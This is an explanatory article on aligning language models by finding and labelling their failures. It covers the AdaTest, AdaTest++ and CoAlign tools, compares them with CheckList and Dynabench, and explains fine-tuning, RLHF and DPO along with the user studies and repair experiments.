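# Aligning language models by having people find and label their failures

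## What it means to align a model by labelling its failures

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. Aligning a model means making it behave as its developers or users intend. One way to do this is failure labelling, in which a person who wants a model to behave in a particular way searches for inputs on which it does not, labels them, uses the labels to change the model, and searches again. The more common method is preference training, in which many people compare replies to a broad sample of prompts (the texts that users send to a model) and the developer trains the model on the comparisons.

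The target behaviour is what a particular user or developer wants the model to do on some class of inputs. A failure is an input on which the model's output departs from the target behaviour, in the judgement of the person who specified it. For example, Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, the paper that introduced the testing tool AdaTest, tested a commercial sentiment classifier from Microsoft, a model that sorts text into positive, negative and neutral. They found that it rated the sentence "I am a racial minority" as negative. The sentence states a fact about its writer, so it is a failure for a user who wants the classifier to give such statements any label but "negative".

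That last condition matters in practice. The classifier also rated "I am tired of being silenced" as negative, which was fine because the sentence is a complaint. Both sentences could come from the same person writing about the same experience, and only someone who knows what the classifier is for can tell which rating was a failure.

### The loop

The loop has four steps.

1. **Search.** The user collects inputs that the classifier probably gets wrong. They can write these by hand, pull them from logs, or have a second language model produce variations on a few examples and keep those that the classifier rates most strongly as negative. The result is a list of suspects, some of them false alarms.
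2. **Label.** The user reads the suspects and records what the classifier should have done with each. "I am an undocumented new hire" goes down as a failure. "I am tired of being silenced" does not.
3. **Change the model.** The usual change is fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of examples. Ribeiro and Lundberg note that a developer can also collect more data or add constraints. Microsoft's *Partnering people with large language models to find and fix bugs* describes mixing the new labels with the original training data, so that the classifier keeps its performance on everything else.
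4. **Search again.** The labelled failures are now training data, so a model that passes them may only have absorbed those sentences. The change may also have created failures that did not exist before. A fresh search, aimed at the changed model, can turn up both problems.

Khani and Ribeiro (2023), in *Collaborative Development of NLP models*, argue that users typically cannot write out the whole target behaviour at the start and train once, because they cannot think of every boundary of what they want or every clash with what the model already does. A loop of finding failures, labelling them and retraining lets users settle boundary cases as they meet them. The loop ends when the search stops turning up failures or the user runs out of time, and failures may remain in either case.

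### The forms a label can take

The easiest label to give is a mark of right or wrong. If there are only two possible answers, marking one wrong also identifies the right one. If a sentiment model chooses between positive, neutral and negative, marking "negative" wrong still leaves two possible answers, and marking a chatbot's two-hundred-word reply wrong gives almost no information about what the right reply would be. Some users cannot judge every case as right or wrong, and *AdaTest++*, the version of the tool in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023), added a "Not sure" option.

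A label can instead be the correct answer, such as "neutral" for the classifier or a rewritten reply for the chatbot. Developers can train the model on it directly. Writing it takes the most effort when the output is long, and the rewritten reply is usually only one of many acceptable ones.

If a model has several rules to follow, the user can name the one it broke, such as "do not give medical advice". The developer can then train a separate detector for that rule, but still has no example of a good reply. The user can also write a sentence of criticism, such as "this never answers the question about the refund", which explains why the reply is bad. But most training methods need a number or a target text, so a person or another model usually has to turn the criticism into a score or a corrected reply first.

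The last form is a comparison of two replies. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, describe comparisons as easy to collect but low in information, because the label omits how much better the winning reply was and why. Both replies may also be bad. People still use comparisons because the alternatives are harder to give consistently. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that people struggled to score text consistently on a fine-grained scale.

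People also often disagree about which text is best. When the researchers on that project each picked the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They agreed with their hired labellers on 38% of the sentiment choices and 46% of the choices between summaries. A method that pools many raters' labels has to deal with this disagreement. A single user labelling their own target behaviour avoids it, though their labels may still be inconsistent from day to day.

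The forms also convert into one another. A bad reply and the user's correction of it make a comparison with a known winner.

### Fine-tuning

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its first, long training, called pretraining, adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens that really come next in the training text get high probability. Fine-tuning continues this on chosen examples. For an input $x$ and a wanted output $y$ made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, the quantity to minimise is

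$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. For the classifier, $y$ is a single label. If the model gives "neutral" a probability of 5% on "I am a racial minority", the loss is about 3.0; at 90% it is about 0.1. Each training step moves all the trainable parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

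*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how fine-tuning a chatbot differs from pretraining. The loss function is the same, but it covers only the reply, so the model does not learn to predict users' questions. The steps are also typically ten to a hundred times smaller, which suits a small data set and a good starting point. For OLMo 2, an open model, the peak step size was $3 \times 10^{-4}$ in pretraining and $1 \times 10^{-5}$ in fine-tuning.

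A model uses many of the same parameters to answer different sentences, so a training step that makes "neutral" more likely for "I am a racial minority" will also change its output on sentences the user never labelled. A few dozen labels can therefore correct a whole class of inputs, but they can also make the model's answers worse well outside that class.

### Preference training

Preference training uses judgements of replies because long replies rarely have one correct version and are often easier to judge than to write. Its standard form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which starts from a fine-tuned model, trains a second model to predict human judgements, and then trains the first to produce replies that the second scores highly. According to Lambert, OpenAI trained InstructGPT using about 10,000 examples for the initial fine-tuning, comparisons on 33,000 prompts,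 and another 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning. Developers now combine preference training with other stages, including reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

The second model is the reward model: it takes a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$ and returns a score $r(x, y)$. Nobody supplies the scores. The developer infers them from comparisons through the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the probability of a person preferring reply $y_1$ to reply $y_2$ is

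$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Only the difference in score counts. Equal scores mean a 50% chance for each reply, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two means 88%. If $y_w$ is the reply that the rater preferred and $y_l$ the other, the reward model trains on the loss

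$$L_R = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the collected comparisons. The loss falls as the preferred replies pull ahead. Once trained, the reward model can score replies that no person has read.

In the reinforcement learning stage the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (usually one called PPO) makes high-scoring replies more probable. The objective is

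$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, the KL divergence measures how far the new model's distribution of replies has drifted from the starting model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that drift is penalised. Without the penalty, training would push the model towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including text unlike anything in the comparisons, where the scores are unreliable. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, since their raters judged style.

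Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The objective above has a known best solution, in which each reply's probability is its old probability times $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

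The rescaling term $Z(x)$ is very expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. Two replies to the same prompt share it, and it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model takes the difference of their rewards. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO):

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

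If training starts from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, both ratios equal one at first and every comparison has the same loss, $\log 2$. Each update raises the probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the other, with more weight on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. The loss still penalises drift from the starting model, through the ratios.

These formulas don't require a broad sample of prompts or many raters. A user with forty failures and a correction for each could run DPO on those forty pairs. The methods differ mainly in where the examples come from and whose judgement they record.

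### Why the search matters

The idea of choosing what to label is older than language models. *From Selection to Generation* (Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in active learning. A learner starts with a pool of unlabelled examples and a limit on how many can be labelled. It picks the examples it expects to be most informative, has an annotator label them, retrains, and repeats until it reaches the limit or the model stops improving. The classic rules pick examples that the model is uncertain about or that differ from those already labelled. Newer systems have a language model write new examples, so the search is no longer limited to the pool. Failure labelling is closely related, but it searches for examples the model gets wrong. The AdaTest searches found many harmless sentences that the classifier called negative with high confidence, which a rule that selects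 for uncertainty would tend to miss.

An invented example shows how much labelling a search can save. Suppose that 1% of the classifier's outputs in ordinary use are failures. A user who labels outputs at random needs 100 labels per failure on average. The chance of seeing at least one failure in $n$ labels is $1 - 0.99^n$, which first reaches 95% at $n = 299$. Now suppose that a search raises the share of failures among the outputs the user reads to 30%. The user then needs only about 3 labels per failure on average, and 9 labels give a 95% chance of seeing one. At ten seconds a label, collecting 50 failures would take about fourteen hours with random sampling and about half an hour with the search.

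Because the search favours failures, their share of the labelled set no longer estimates how often the model fails in use. In the example, 30% of the labelled inputs are failures, thirty times the true rate. Statisticians can correct this bias if they know how likely each input was to enter the sample. They weight each input in inverse proportion to that probability, so an input that the search made ten times likelier counts a tenth as much. *Active Testing* (2021) uses such weights to measure a model's error from a chosen sample. The weights are of little help when a language model invents the inputs and a person keeps the interesting ones, because nobody knows the probabilities. Labelling a separate random sample would provide an estimate of the failure rate. The chosen set may still be good training data. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) found that for neural networks trained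 with few labels, the bias can help and correcting it can do harm.

A random sample reveals little about very rare failures. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that if the failure rate is far below one in $n$, a sample of $n$ almost always contains no failures, whether the true rate is one in ten billion or far smaller. Such failures can matter because a widely used model handles many more inputs than any test set holds. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimate probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$ by splitting a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, five stages, each with a one-in-ten chance given the stage before, have a combined probability of one in 100,000. Their experiments cover only single output tokens in models of one to four layers, a much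 simpler setting than a chatbot writing full replies. Estimating a failure rate is also a different task from finding a failure, since one example is enough to show that a problem exists and to start correcting it, but not to show how often it occurs.

### Shortcut, overgeneralisation and interference

A correction can go wrong in several ways, and a single wrong answer can be an instance of more than one.

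A shortcut is a simpler rule that fits the labelled examples but is not the target behaviour. Khani and Ribeiro describe a user who wants a model to treat religion as carrying no sentiment, and who adds neutral sentences containing religious words. Both the user's intended rule and the shortcut "all sentences with religious terms are neutral" fit every one of those labels, so the training loss on those sentences does not distinguish between them.

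A model overgeneralises when it applies a correction to inputs the correction was not meant for. Ribeiro and Lundberg fine-tuned an open-source sentiment model on harmless statements, many of them about immigration, that it had wrongly rated as negative. Afterwards, the model often also rated strongly worded sentences about immigration as neutral, such as "I oppose the Muslim ban", which should have stayed negative. A model can also generalise too little from a correction, handling the topics the user labelled but still failing on sentences from a related topic, such as "I have a work visa".

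Interference is the damage that training on one behaviour does to another behaviour the model already had right. For example, a classifier that correctly rated "I love Islam" as positive may rate it as neutral after being trained on how to treat religion. A user who keeps searching among sentences about religion has a fair chance of noticing this error. That search will miss any damage to how the classifier rates film reviews, so the user needs to check the old behaviour separately.

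## AdaTest: a user and a language model search for failures together

To find a model's failures, someone has to think of inputs that the model might get wrong. Before AdaTest, people mostly did this themselves. Two earlier tools made it easier. CheckList turned one person's idea into hundreds of test sentences, and Dynabench collected ideas from a crowd.

### CheckList and Dynabench

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a grid that users fill with tests. Each row is an ability that most language tasks need, such as handling negation or typing errors, and each column is a type of test. The simplest type is a set of easy sentences with known answers. Other types change a sentence and check the effect on the output. For example, swapping one city for another should not change the predicted sentiment, and adding "You are lame" to a message should not make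 the prediction more positive.

The user writes a template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" to get many sentences from one idea, and the software fills the slots with every combination of words from a set of lists. Google's commercial sentiment classifier failed on 76.4% of the sentences from that template. Microsoft's sentiment team found many new failures in its own product in a session of about five hours, even though customers had been reporting errors in it for years.

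A template covers only the phrasings its author thought of. One CheckList template produced sentences like "I am a black woman", and the commercial classifiers rated all of them neutral. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that this did not mean the classifiers were fair, and two years later AdaTest found that Microsoft's classifier rated "I am a racial minority" as negative. Language models can now write templates too, and *AutoTestForge* (2025) reports that these exposed errors more often, on average, than templates designed by people.

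*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes a website where people try to write inputs that fool a model. They see the model's answer immediately, and other people check whether it was wrong. The developers then retrain the model on the collected examples and open another round. This is a form of failure labelling done by a crowd rather than a single user. On the first four tasks, between 33% and 44% of the examples fooled the model and passed the check.

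A round of Dynabench can take months, and its examples are fairly expensive. An example for one of its data sets cost about a dollar to write and check, compared with 50 to 64 cents for ordinary examples, and Kiela and colleagues expected costs to rise as models became harder to fool. The platform also focused on tasks such as classification, where it is easy to tell that an answer is wrong.

### How the search works

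In AdaTest, one language model, the generator, writes candidate inputs, and a person judges them to find failures in a second model, the target. Ribeiro and Lundberg used GPT-3 as the generator.

A test consists of an input and an expectation about the output. The expectation can specify the right answer or only rule out a wrong one, as in "the rating of this sentence should not be negative". It can also require that two inputs get the same output, or that the output has some property. For example, a user can test a text generator by asking it to continue "Immigrants are" and requiring that a separate classifier does not flag the result as toxic.

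Each test gets a failure score, which is high if the target model fails. The score can be a simple pass or fail, but a continuous score is more useful for searching because it also shows which sentences the model barely gets right. For example, if the expectation is "not negative", the score can be the probability that the target model assigns to "negative".

The user sorts tests into a tree of topics, like folders on a computer. In the sentiment example, a folder called "Sensitive" has subfolders called "Racial" and "Immigration". The tree improves the generator's suggestions, which are better for a narrow topic than for a broad one.

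A search round begins when the user opens a topic and requests suggestions. AdaTest builds a prompt from about seven of the topic's existing tests. It favours tests with high failure scores, but it also adds random noise to the scores, skips some tests at random, and penalises tests that resemble those already chosen, so that one striking failure doesn't dominate every prompt. It puts the highest-scoring tests last, where they most influence what the generator writes next.

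The generator then continues the list with one new item, and AdaTest repeats this to get 25 to 150 proposals. It collects them one at a time because the items in a long generated list tend to drift towards a single theme. AdaTest runs the target model on all the proposals and sorts them by failure score. The user reads the top few and accepts those that are valid and on topic, which can then be used in the next prompt.

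Repeating this moves the search towards failures, even if the user starts without any. One participant in a user study was testing how a sentiment classifier handled negation. They accepted the suggestion "This is not good", for which the classifier's confidence in "positive" was 0. The next suggestion they accepted, a less direct complaint about a pizza, raised the confidence to 0.28. A similar complaint about escargot raised it to 0.6, and "I didn't think the eggs were very good" raised it to 0.94.

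Many of the generator's proposals are invalid or off topic, but the method still works because a person can reject a bad sentence much faster than they can write a good one.

A finished tree is also a good starting point for testing another model. When Ribeiro and Lundberg ran the tree built on Microsoft's classifier through Google's, most topics revealed failures immediately. But a fixed set of tests would have missed failures on immigration in both Google's and Amazon's classifiers. The existing immigration tests revealed none in Google's, but one round of suggestions produced "I am an immigrant myself", which Google's classifier rated as negative. The enlarged topic revealed no failures in Amazon's classifier until another round produced "I am a DREAMer".

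### Repairing the immigration failures

Once the search has produced enough failures, the user moves to an outer loop, fine-tuning the target model on the accepted tests and then searching again. Microsoft describes this process for RoBERTa-Large, the open-source sentiment model from the earlier example, which had overgeneralised by rating harmless statements about immigration as negative.

After the first fix, the fine-tuned model passed every test it had failed before, but the next search revealed that it now rated almost every sentence about immigration as neutral. The first labels could not have prevented this shortcut, because none of the sentences they covered should have been rated negative.

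The second batch of labels covered sentences that should stay negative, such as "I am against all deportations". After fine-tuning on both batches, the model rated both kinds of sentence correctly. The second round also settled how the model should rate a statement opposing deportations, which is not obviously negative. Microsoft treats it as negative for a model meant to detect whether a text is for or against something. A user who wanted the model for a different task could have labelled it differently.

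Microsoft says that a few rounds drastically reduce how many new failures a repair introduces, but that other shortcuts may remain in the model.

### How much faster people found failures

Ribeiro and Lundberg had ten people with a background in machine learning and language processing test Microsoft's sentiment classifier and GPT-2, an early text generator used here for auto-complete. Each person did eight tasks of eight minutes, some with AdaTest and some with CheckList, and started each task with four tests that the target model passed.

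Participants found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with the CheckList interface. The gain held across models and topics, except in one case where a participant found one fewer failure with AdaTest. The count excluded invalid tests and near-duplicates, so they don't explain the gap. Seeing the model's scores in real time doesn't explain it either, because the CheckList interface also showed them. The study measured how many failures people found, but not how serious the failures were.

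Some of the failures depended on small differences in wording. The classifier correctly rated "I really liked this place" as positive but rated "I really like this place" as neutral. Earlier CheckList tests had found failure rates of 4% and 0% for the same classifier on two of the study's topics, so a low failure rate on templates was weak evidence that the classifier could handle similar phrasings.

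A second study had 24 participants in the US, half progressive and half conservative, with no background in programming or machine learning. They tested the Perspective API, a model that websites use to detect toxic comments, by looking for acceptable political statements that it rated as toxic. For each topic, they spent five minutes with an improved version of the Dynabench interface and then ten minutes with AdaTest. They found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest.

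Participants in this study always used AdaTest second, so some of the gain could have come from practice. With the Dynabench-like tool, they improved by a factor of 2.5 between their first and second topics, which Ribeiro and Lundberg used as a loose upper limit on the effect of practice. If practice did account for that much, AdaTest would still have been about four times as fast.

The participants wrote tests for their own political side and for the other side, playing someone who held those views. Six other people then checked whether they could see themselves posting the statements written for their own side. They approved tests written by someone from the other side only half as often as tests written by someone from their own. AdaTest can supply many candidate tests, but the user still has to know which ones are acceptable to the people in question. A company that wants to find failures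 affecting a particular group should therefore have members of that group do the labelling.

AdaTest also helped find failures in models that do more than sort text into categories. A bilingual speaker with no technical background tested two commercial systems for 20 minutes each, dividing the time between AdaTest and a Dynabench-like interface. In a translation system, the speaker found 32 gender errors with AdaTest and 4 with the other interface. In a system that picks out people's names, the speaker found 16 errors with AdaTest, such as treating a dog's name as a person's, and none with the other interface. Only one person took part, but the results fit those of the larger studies.

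### Whether the repairs held up

Finding failures quickly is only useful if fixing them doesn't cause as many new ones. Ribeiro and Lundberg tested this on two versions of RoBERTa-Large, one that judged whether two Quora questions were duplicates and one that classified sentiment. They evaluated both with existing CheckList test suites and counted a topic as failing if the model got more than 20% of its tests wrong. At the start, the duplicate-question model failed 22 of 53 topics and the sentiment model failed 11 of 39.

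They then tried to repair six of the worst topics for each model. For the CheckList repair, they used 50 template sentences per topic. For the AdaTest repair, they started with five examples per topic and ran the full loop until failures became hard to find. Each duplicate-question topic took about three rounds and produced an average of 41.6 tests, while each sentiment topic took about four rounds and produced an average of 55.8. For both repairs, they mixed the new examples with an equal amount of the original training data.

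In the vast majority of cases, the AdaTest repairs fixed the topics used for training and some others, without breaking any. The CheckList repairs often broke topics that the model had passed before. The comparison should, if anything, have favoured CheckList, because it used CheckList's own tests.

Ribeiro and Lundberg also measured accuracy on other data after training on all six topics:

| Accuracy (%) | Before repair | CheckList data | AdaTest data |
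|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate questions: ordinary validation data | 91.9 | 91.0 | 91.1 |
| Duplicate questions: PAWS | 44.4 | 32.9 | 53.8 |
| Sentiment: ordinary validation data | 76.8 | 76.3 | 75.8 |
| Sentiment: DynaSent, first round | 62.0 | 63.0 | 67.0 |

PAWS is a set of difficult sentence pairs made by scrambling words, so the two sentences in a pair can share most of their words but differ in meaning. The AdaTest repair raised accuracy on PAWS by more than nine points, to 53.8%, which is still not much better than random guessing. The CheckList repair lowered accuracy by more than eleven points. The AdaTest repair's gain was smaller on DynaSent, which grew out of the Dynabench project.

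The models repaired with AdaTest scored slightly lower on ordinary data. The duplicate-question model lost 0.8 points, a statistically significant drop, and the sentiment model lost one point, which was not significant. A loss of that size could still matter for a product that mostly handles ordinary inputs.

More data alone does not achieve the same result. Ribeiro and Lundberg trained the duplicate-question model on thousands of labelled examples from Polyjuice, an earlier tool that generates altered versions of existing sentences. This fixed two topics, broke one and left PAWS accuracy at 37.8%, whereas AdaTest fixed eleven topics and broke none with 250 labels.

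### Why one round is not enough

AdaTest's suggestions vary more in length and structure than sentences from a template, which could have explained why its repairs worked better. To check, Ribeiro and Lundberg also trained models on first-round AdaTest data alone. Despite the added variety, these models tended to start failing on other topics too. The CheckList results were similar with up to 500 examples per topic, so using more templates did not solve the problem either.

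The duplicate-question model shows how this happens. One topic contained pairs such as "How do I become more patient?" and "How do I become less irritable?", which are duplicates because the two adjectives are opposites. A model can fit those labels by ignoring the adjectives and learning that a "more" question and a "less" question are duplicates. That rule is wrong for "more patient" and "less patient", a pair from another topic in the suite.

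A new search after the first fix confirmed that the model gave too little weight to the adjectives. It treated "more British" and "less American" as duplicates. It also treated "more" with an adjective as a duplicate of "more" with the opposite adjective. The user could label these pairs as different and train again. No topic in the CheckList suite tested for those exact errors, so a developer who relied on the suite would not have seen them directly.

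The first labels are a poor sample of what the user wants because they come from one kind of mistake. The model can learn from them which way to change its behaviour, but not how far. Ribeiro and Lundberg observed that early rounds often left overall performance unchanged or made it worse, until later labels covered the rest of the target behaviour.

Other researchers have tested whether repeated rounds help when people write all the examples. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers write statements about ten passages of text. A model then had to classify whether each statement followed from its passage. One group wrote without seeing a model, another tried to fool a fixed model, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round.

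After 20 rounds, the model trained on the third group's examples was the best, with 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary examples. It also beat the model trained on examples that fooled the fixed model, which suggests that continuing to update the target helps. But the model trained on ordinary examples was still ahead after the first four rounds, and each example written against a model cost about twice as much. AdaTest's repairs took only three or four rounds, though they aimed at a much narrower topic and began with a model that already did the wider task fairly well.

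The benefits also did not extend to two test sets that were not about the ten passages, where all of Wallace and colleagues' final models did about as well as the model they had started from. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021), a large randomised study, found that training on questions written to fool a model usually helped on other questions of that kind but made models worse on a varied collection of other test sets.

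This makes the gains on PAWS and DynaSent less impressive, because both consist of hard examples, where this kind of training would be most likely to help. AdaTest has some protection against the harm that Kaushik and colleagues found, since half of its training mixture is original data. Kiela and colleagues cite an experiment in which question-answering models trained only on adversarial examples got worse at ordinary questions, while models trained on both kinds did not.

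### A test on a real product

The best evidence that AdaTest helps with ordinary inputs comes from a team at a large software company that was building a classifier to detect tasks in emails and meeting notes, such as "I will run the experiment tomorrow". Over three months, the team had collected and labelled data, tested the model with CheckList, and used GPT-3 to write extra training examples for the failures they found.

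Two members of the team then used AdaTest for an hour and found many failures they had not known about, including some they thought they had already fixed. One of them spent about three more hours fixing the failures. Here too, the first fixes caused new problems. After the model learned to recognise passive sentences such as "the experiment will be run next week" as tasks, it also mistook "the event will be attended by the dean" for a task. The next search revealed the error, and the team member corrected it.

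Ribeiro and Lundberg then compared the models on two new data sets, which they had collected and labelled from sources the team had not used for training. They measured the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the real tasks and raises few false alarms. On the first data set, the original model scored 51.4, the model with the team's GPT-3 examples scored 65.6, and the model with AdaTest examples scored 77.3. On the second, the three models scored 54.4, 66.0 and 76.5.

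This is a large improvement for about four hours of work, and the test data came from real use. But the team had already spent three months learning about the problem, and no other team repeated the exercise. The result shows that AdaTest can add a lot to a normal development process, but not that it can replace one.

### What the repair experiments leave open

All the repair experiments used classifiers. People searched for failures in GPT-2 and a translation system, but Ribeiro and Lundberg did not report repairing either. Repairing a text generator would be harder, because marking a long output as wrong does not provide a better one.

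The user also decides when to stop. In the experiments, users stopped when new failures became hard to find, which could mean either that the model had few left or that they were searching in the wrong places. They were searching in the wrong places at least some of the time, since Khani and Ribeiro later found about five more kinds of failure per topic in models that had been repaired using AdaTest.

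Part of the problem is that AdaTest writes new tests that resemble the ones it already has. *Beyond Testers' Biases* (2023) argues that testers tend to explore areas close to their current ideas, and introduces a tool called Weaver to counter this. Weaver uses a language model to generate a map of concepts related to the task, then recommends a varied selection of them to the tester. Before writing tests, the tester can see which areas they have not covered.

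### AdaTest++

*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* addressed a related weakness. AdaTest users could steer the generator only by choosing examples, and they had to come up with the topics and first examples themselves. The paper's tool, AdaTest++, lets users type a request in plain English, such as "Write sentences about friendship". It also always shows the topic tree, with the number of passed and failed tests in each folder, and moves tests marked "Not sure" to a separate folder for later.

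The researchers then watched six experts on algorithmic harm use an early version. The experts drew on what they already knew about language models, and when they found a failure they tried to guess its cause. One noticed that a sentiment classifier rated "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, and suspected that it would make the same mistake on any sentence with a happy first half and an unhappy second half. The researchers turned these strategies into five fill-in-the-blank requests that less experienced users could choose from a menu. With one of them, users can quickly test a guess like this by requesting sentences that follow a given pattern.

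Six people from a technology company each used the finished tool on their own for half an hour. Three tested Microsoft's sentiment classifier for bias. The other three tested a question-answering bot built on GPT-3, counting an answer as a failure if it was very likely false. GPT-3 was also the tool's generator, so it generated many of the questions that it then answered incorrectly.

The participants found an average of 0.83 failures per minute. Earlier studies had reported 0.2 to 0.5 for CheckList and 0.6 to 2 for AdaTest, but their participants had a specific topic and a set of starting tests, which made the job easier. About 80% of the failures in the sentiment task and just under two thirds in the question-answering task came from the generator's suggestions, and the participants wrote the rest themselves.

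The six people covered 26 topics between them. The sentiment classifier rated "He was born into a wealthy family" as positive, but rated the same sentence with "poor" instead of "wealthy" as negative. The question-answering bot's answers included made-up restaurants in Seattle, errors in simple arithmetic, and a claim that the evidence for a round Earth came from myths and legends.

The bot's answers were also harder to judge. People testing it marked an average of 6.3 tests as "Not sure", compared with 1.6 for the sentiment classifier. Many of these tests were questions of opinion, such as whether iPhones are better than Android phones, and the instructions did not make clear how to judge the answers. A developer would need to decide what counts as a good answer before using the labels for training.

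The study was small and had no control group, so it cannot show how much each new feature helped. It did show that once participants had a theory about a failure, they often looked only for examples that supported it. Two people who thought the bot was bad at arithmetic did not save the questions it answered correctly. Another participant asked for sentences showing bias against Mormons but did not look for unbiased sentences about Mormons, which would have shown whether the mere mention of the group was causing the error.

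This habit could also undermine attempts to fix the model. The saved tests would contain many failures and few nearby cases that the model already got right, so a model trained on them could easily learn a shortcut. The researchers did not test this, because participants only searched for failures and nobody retrained either model.

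## CoAlign: fixing one behaviour without breaking another

AdaTest users work on one topic at a time and have to notice for themselves when a repair affects cases it shouldn't. This is harder when several people repair the same model. One user may teach a sentiment classifier that religion carries no sentiment, while another teaches it that sentences of the form "I love X" are positive. Both rules apply to "I love Islam", but neither user is likely to think of testing it.

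In *Collaborative Alignment of NLP models*, Khani and Ribeiro present CoAlign, a system for this situation, which they called CoDev in the paper's first version. Each user teaches the model a concept, which is a class of inputs and the outputs the user wants for them. One example is "Religion carries no sentiment". Another comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. "All small cats like tuna" follows from "All cats like tuna", because a claim about all cats covers the small ones.

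A model trained on pairs like the one about cats may learn the shortcut that a more specific sentence always follows from a more general one. It would then wrongly predict that "Some small cats like tuna" follows from "Some cats like tuna". The user who taught the first concept may never have thought about sentences with "some".

### The objective

Suppose that $k$ users each teach one concept. Let $f(x)$ be the correct label for a text $x$, and let $\hat f$ be the model. The base data is what the model originally trained on, and $P_0$ is the distribution of its inputs. $P_i$ is the distribution of inputs in concept $i$. The goal is to minimise

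$$\frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_i}\big[\hat f(x)\neq f(x)\big],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the model is wrong and 0 if it is right. This is the error rate on the base data and on each concept, averaged with equal weights.

Equal weights are a debatable choice. Suppose nine concepts each go from 50% errors to 10%, while errors on the base data rise from 5% to 15%. The objective falls from 45.5% to 10.5%, but if nearly all of a product's inputs resemble the base data, its users will see about three times as many errors as before.

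Nobody can compute this objective directly, because users cannot draw random samples from their own concepts. For CoAlign, users need only be able to supply a few examples, tell whether a given text belongs to their concept, and label it correctly. CoAlign also assumes that each text has one correct label that all the users would accept.

### A small model for each concept

CoAlign trains one global model, plus a local model for each concept. The global model is the one users want to improve, and it has to handle the base data and every concept. Each local model learns only from the labels for its concept. This is an easier task, because a simple rule is often nearly right within a narrow class of inputs, and the local model can learn such a rule from a few labels.

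The local model makes the search more efficient. If the two models label a sentence differently, at least one is wrong, so the user's label always corrects a mistake. AdaTest scores a sentence against an expectation the user has set, such as "not negative". CoAlign scores it by how much the two models disagree, which changes as the local model learns more about what the user wants.

The procedure for one concept is as follows.

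1. The user supplies a few labelled examples. CoAlign trains the local model on them, and trains the global model on the base data and any earlier concepts.
2. CoAlign builds a prompt from the concept's examples, choosing each with a probability proportional to the disagreement $|\hat f(x)-\hat f_i(x)|$, where $\hat f_i$ is the local model. GPT-3 then writes similar examples. A prompt with many examples keeps GPT-3 inside the concept, while a shorter one lets it explore more widely.
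3. CoAlign selects a batch of the new examples, again favouring disagreement. The user rejects any that fall outside the concept and labels the rest.
4. After several batches, CoAlign fine-tunes both models on the enlarged set of labels. It continues from their last saved versions, because training from scratch would keep the user waiting.
5. The process repeats until a round adds no new labels.

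In a pilot study, one user taught a sentiment classifier about Islam, starting with examples such as "Alice practices Islam", labelled neutral. The global model wrongly rated "Alice practices Islam daily" as negative. The local model rated "Alice is a radical Islamist" as neutral, which the user considered wrong. The same search therefore found both errors in the classifier and gaps in what the user had specified so far.

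The search can miss an error if both models make it. CoAlign guards against this by sometimes showing the user sentences on which the models agree, though it does so less often as the local model improves. The search can also miss part of a concept if GPT-3 never generates sentences from that part, given the examples it has.

### Checking the earlier concepts

After a user finishes teaching a concept, CoAlign uses the same search to compare the new global model with the local model for each earlier concept. The user who taught an earlier concept has to add more labelled data only if the search finds a new disagreement with that concept's local model.

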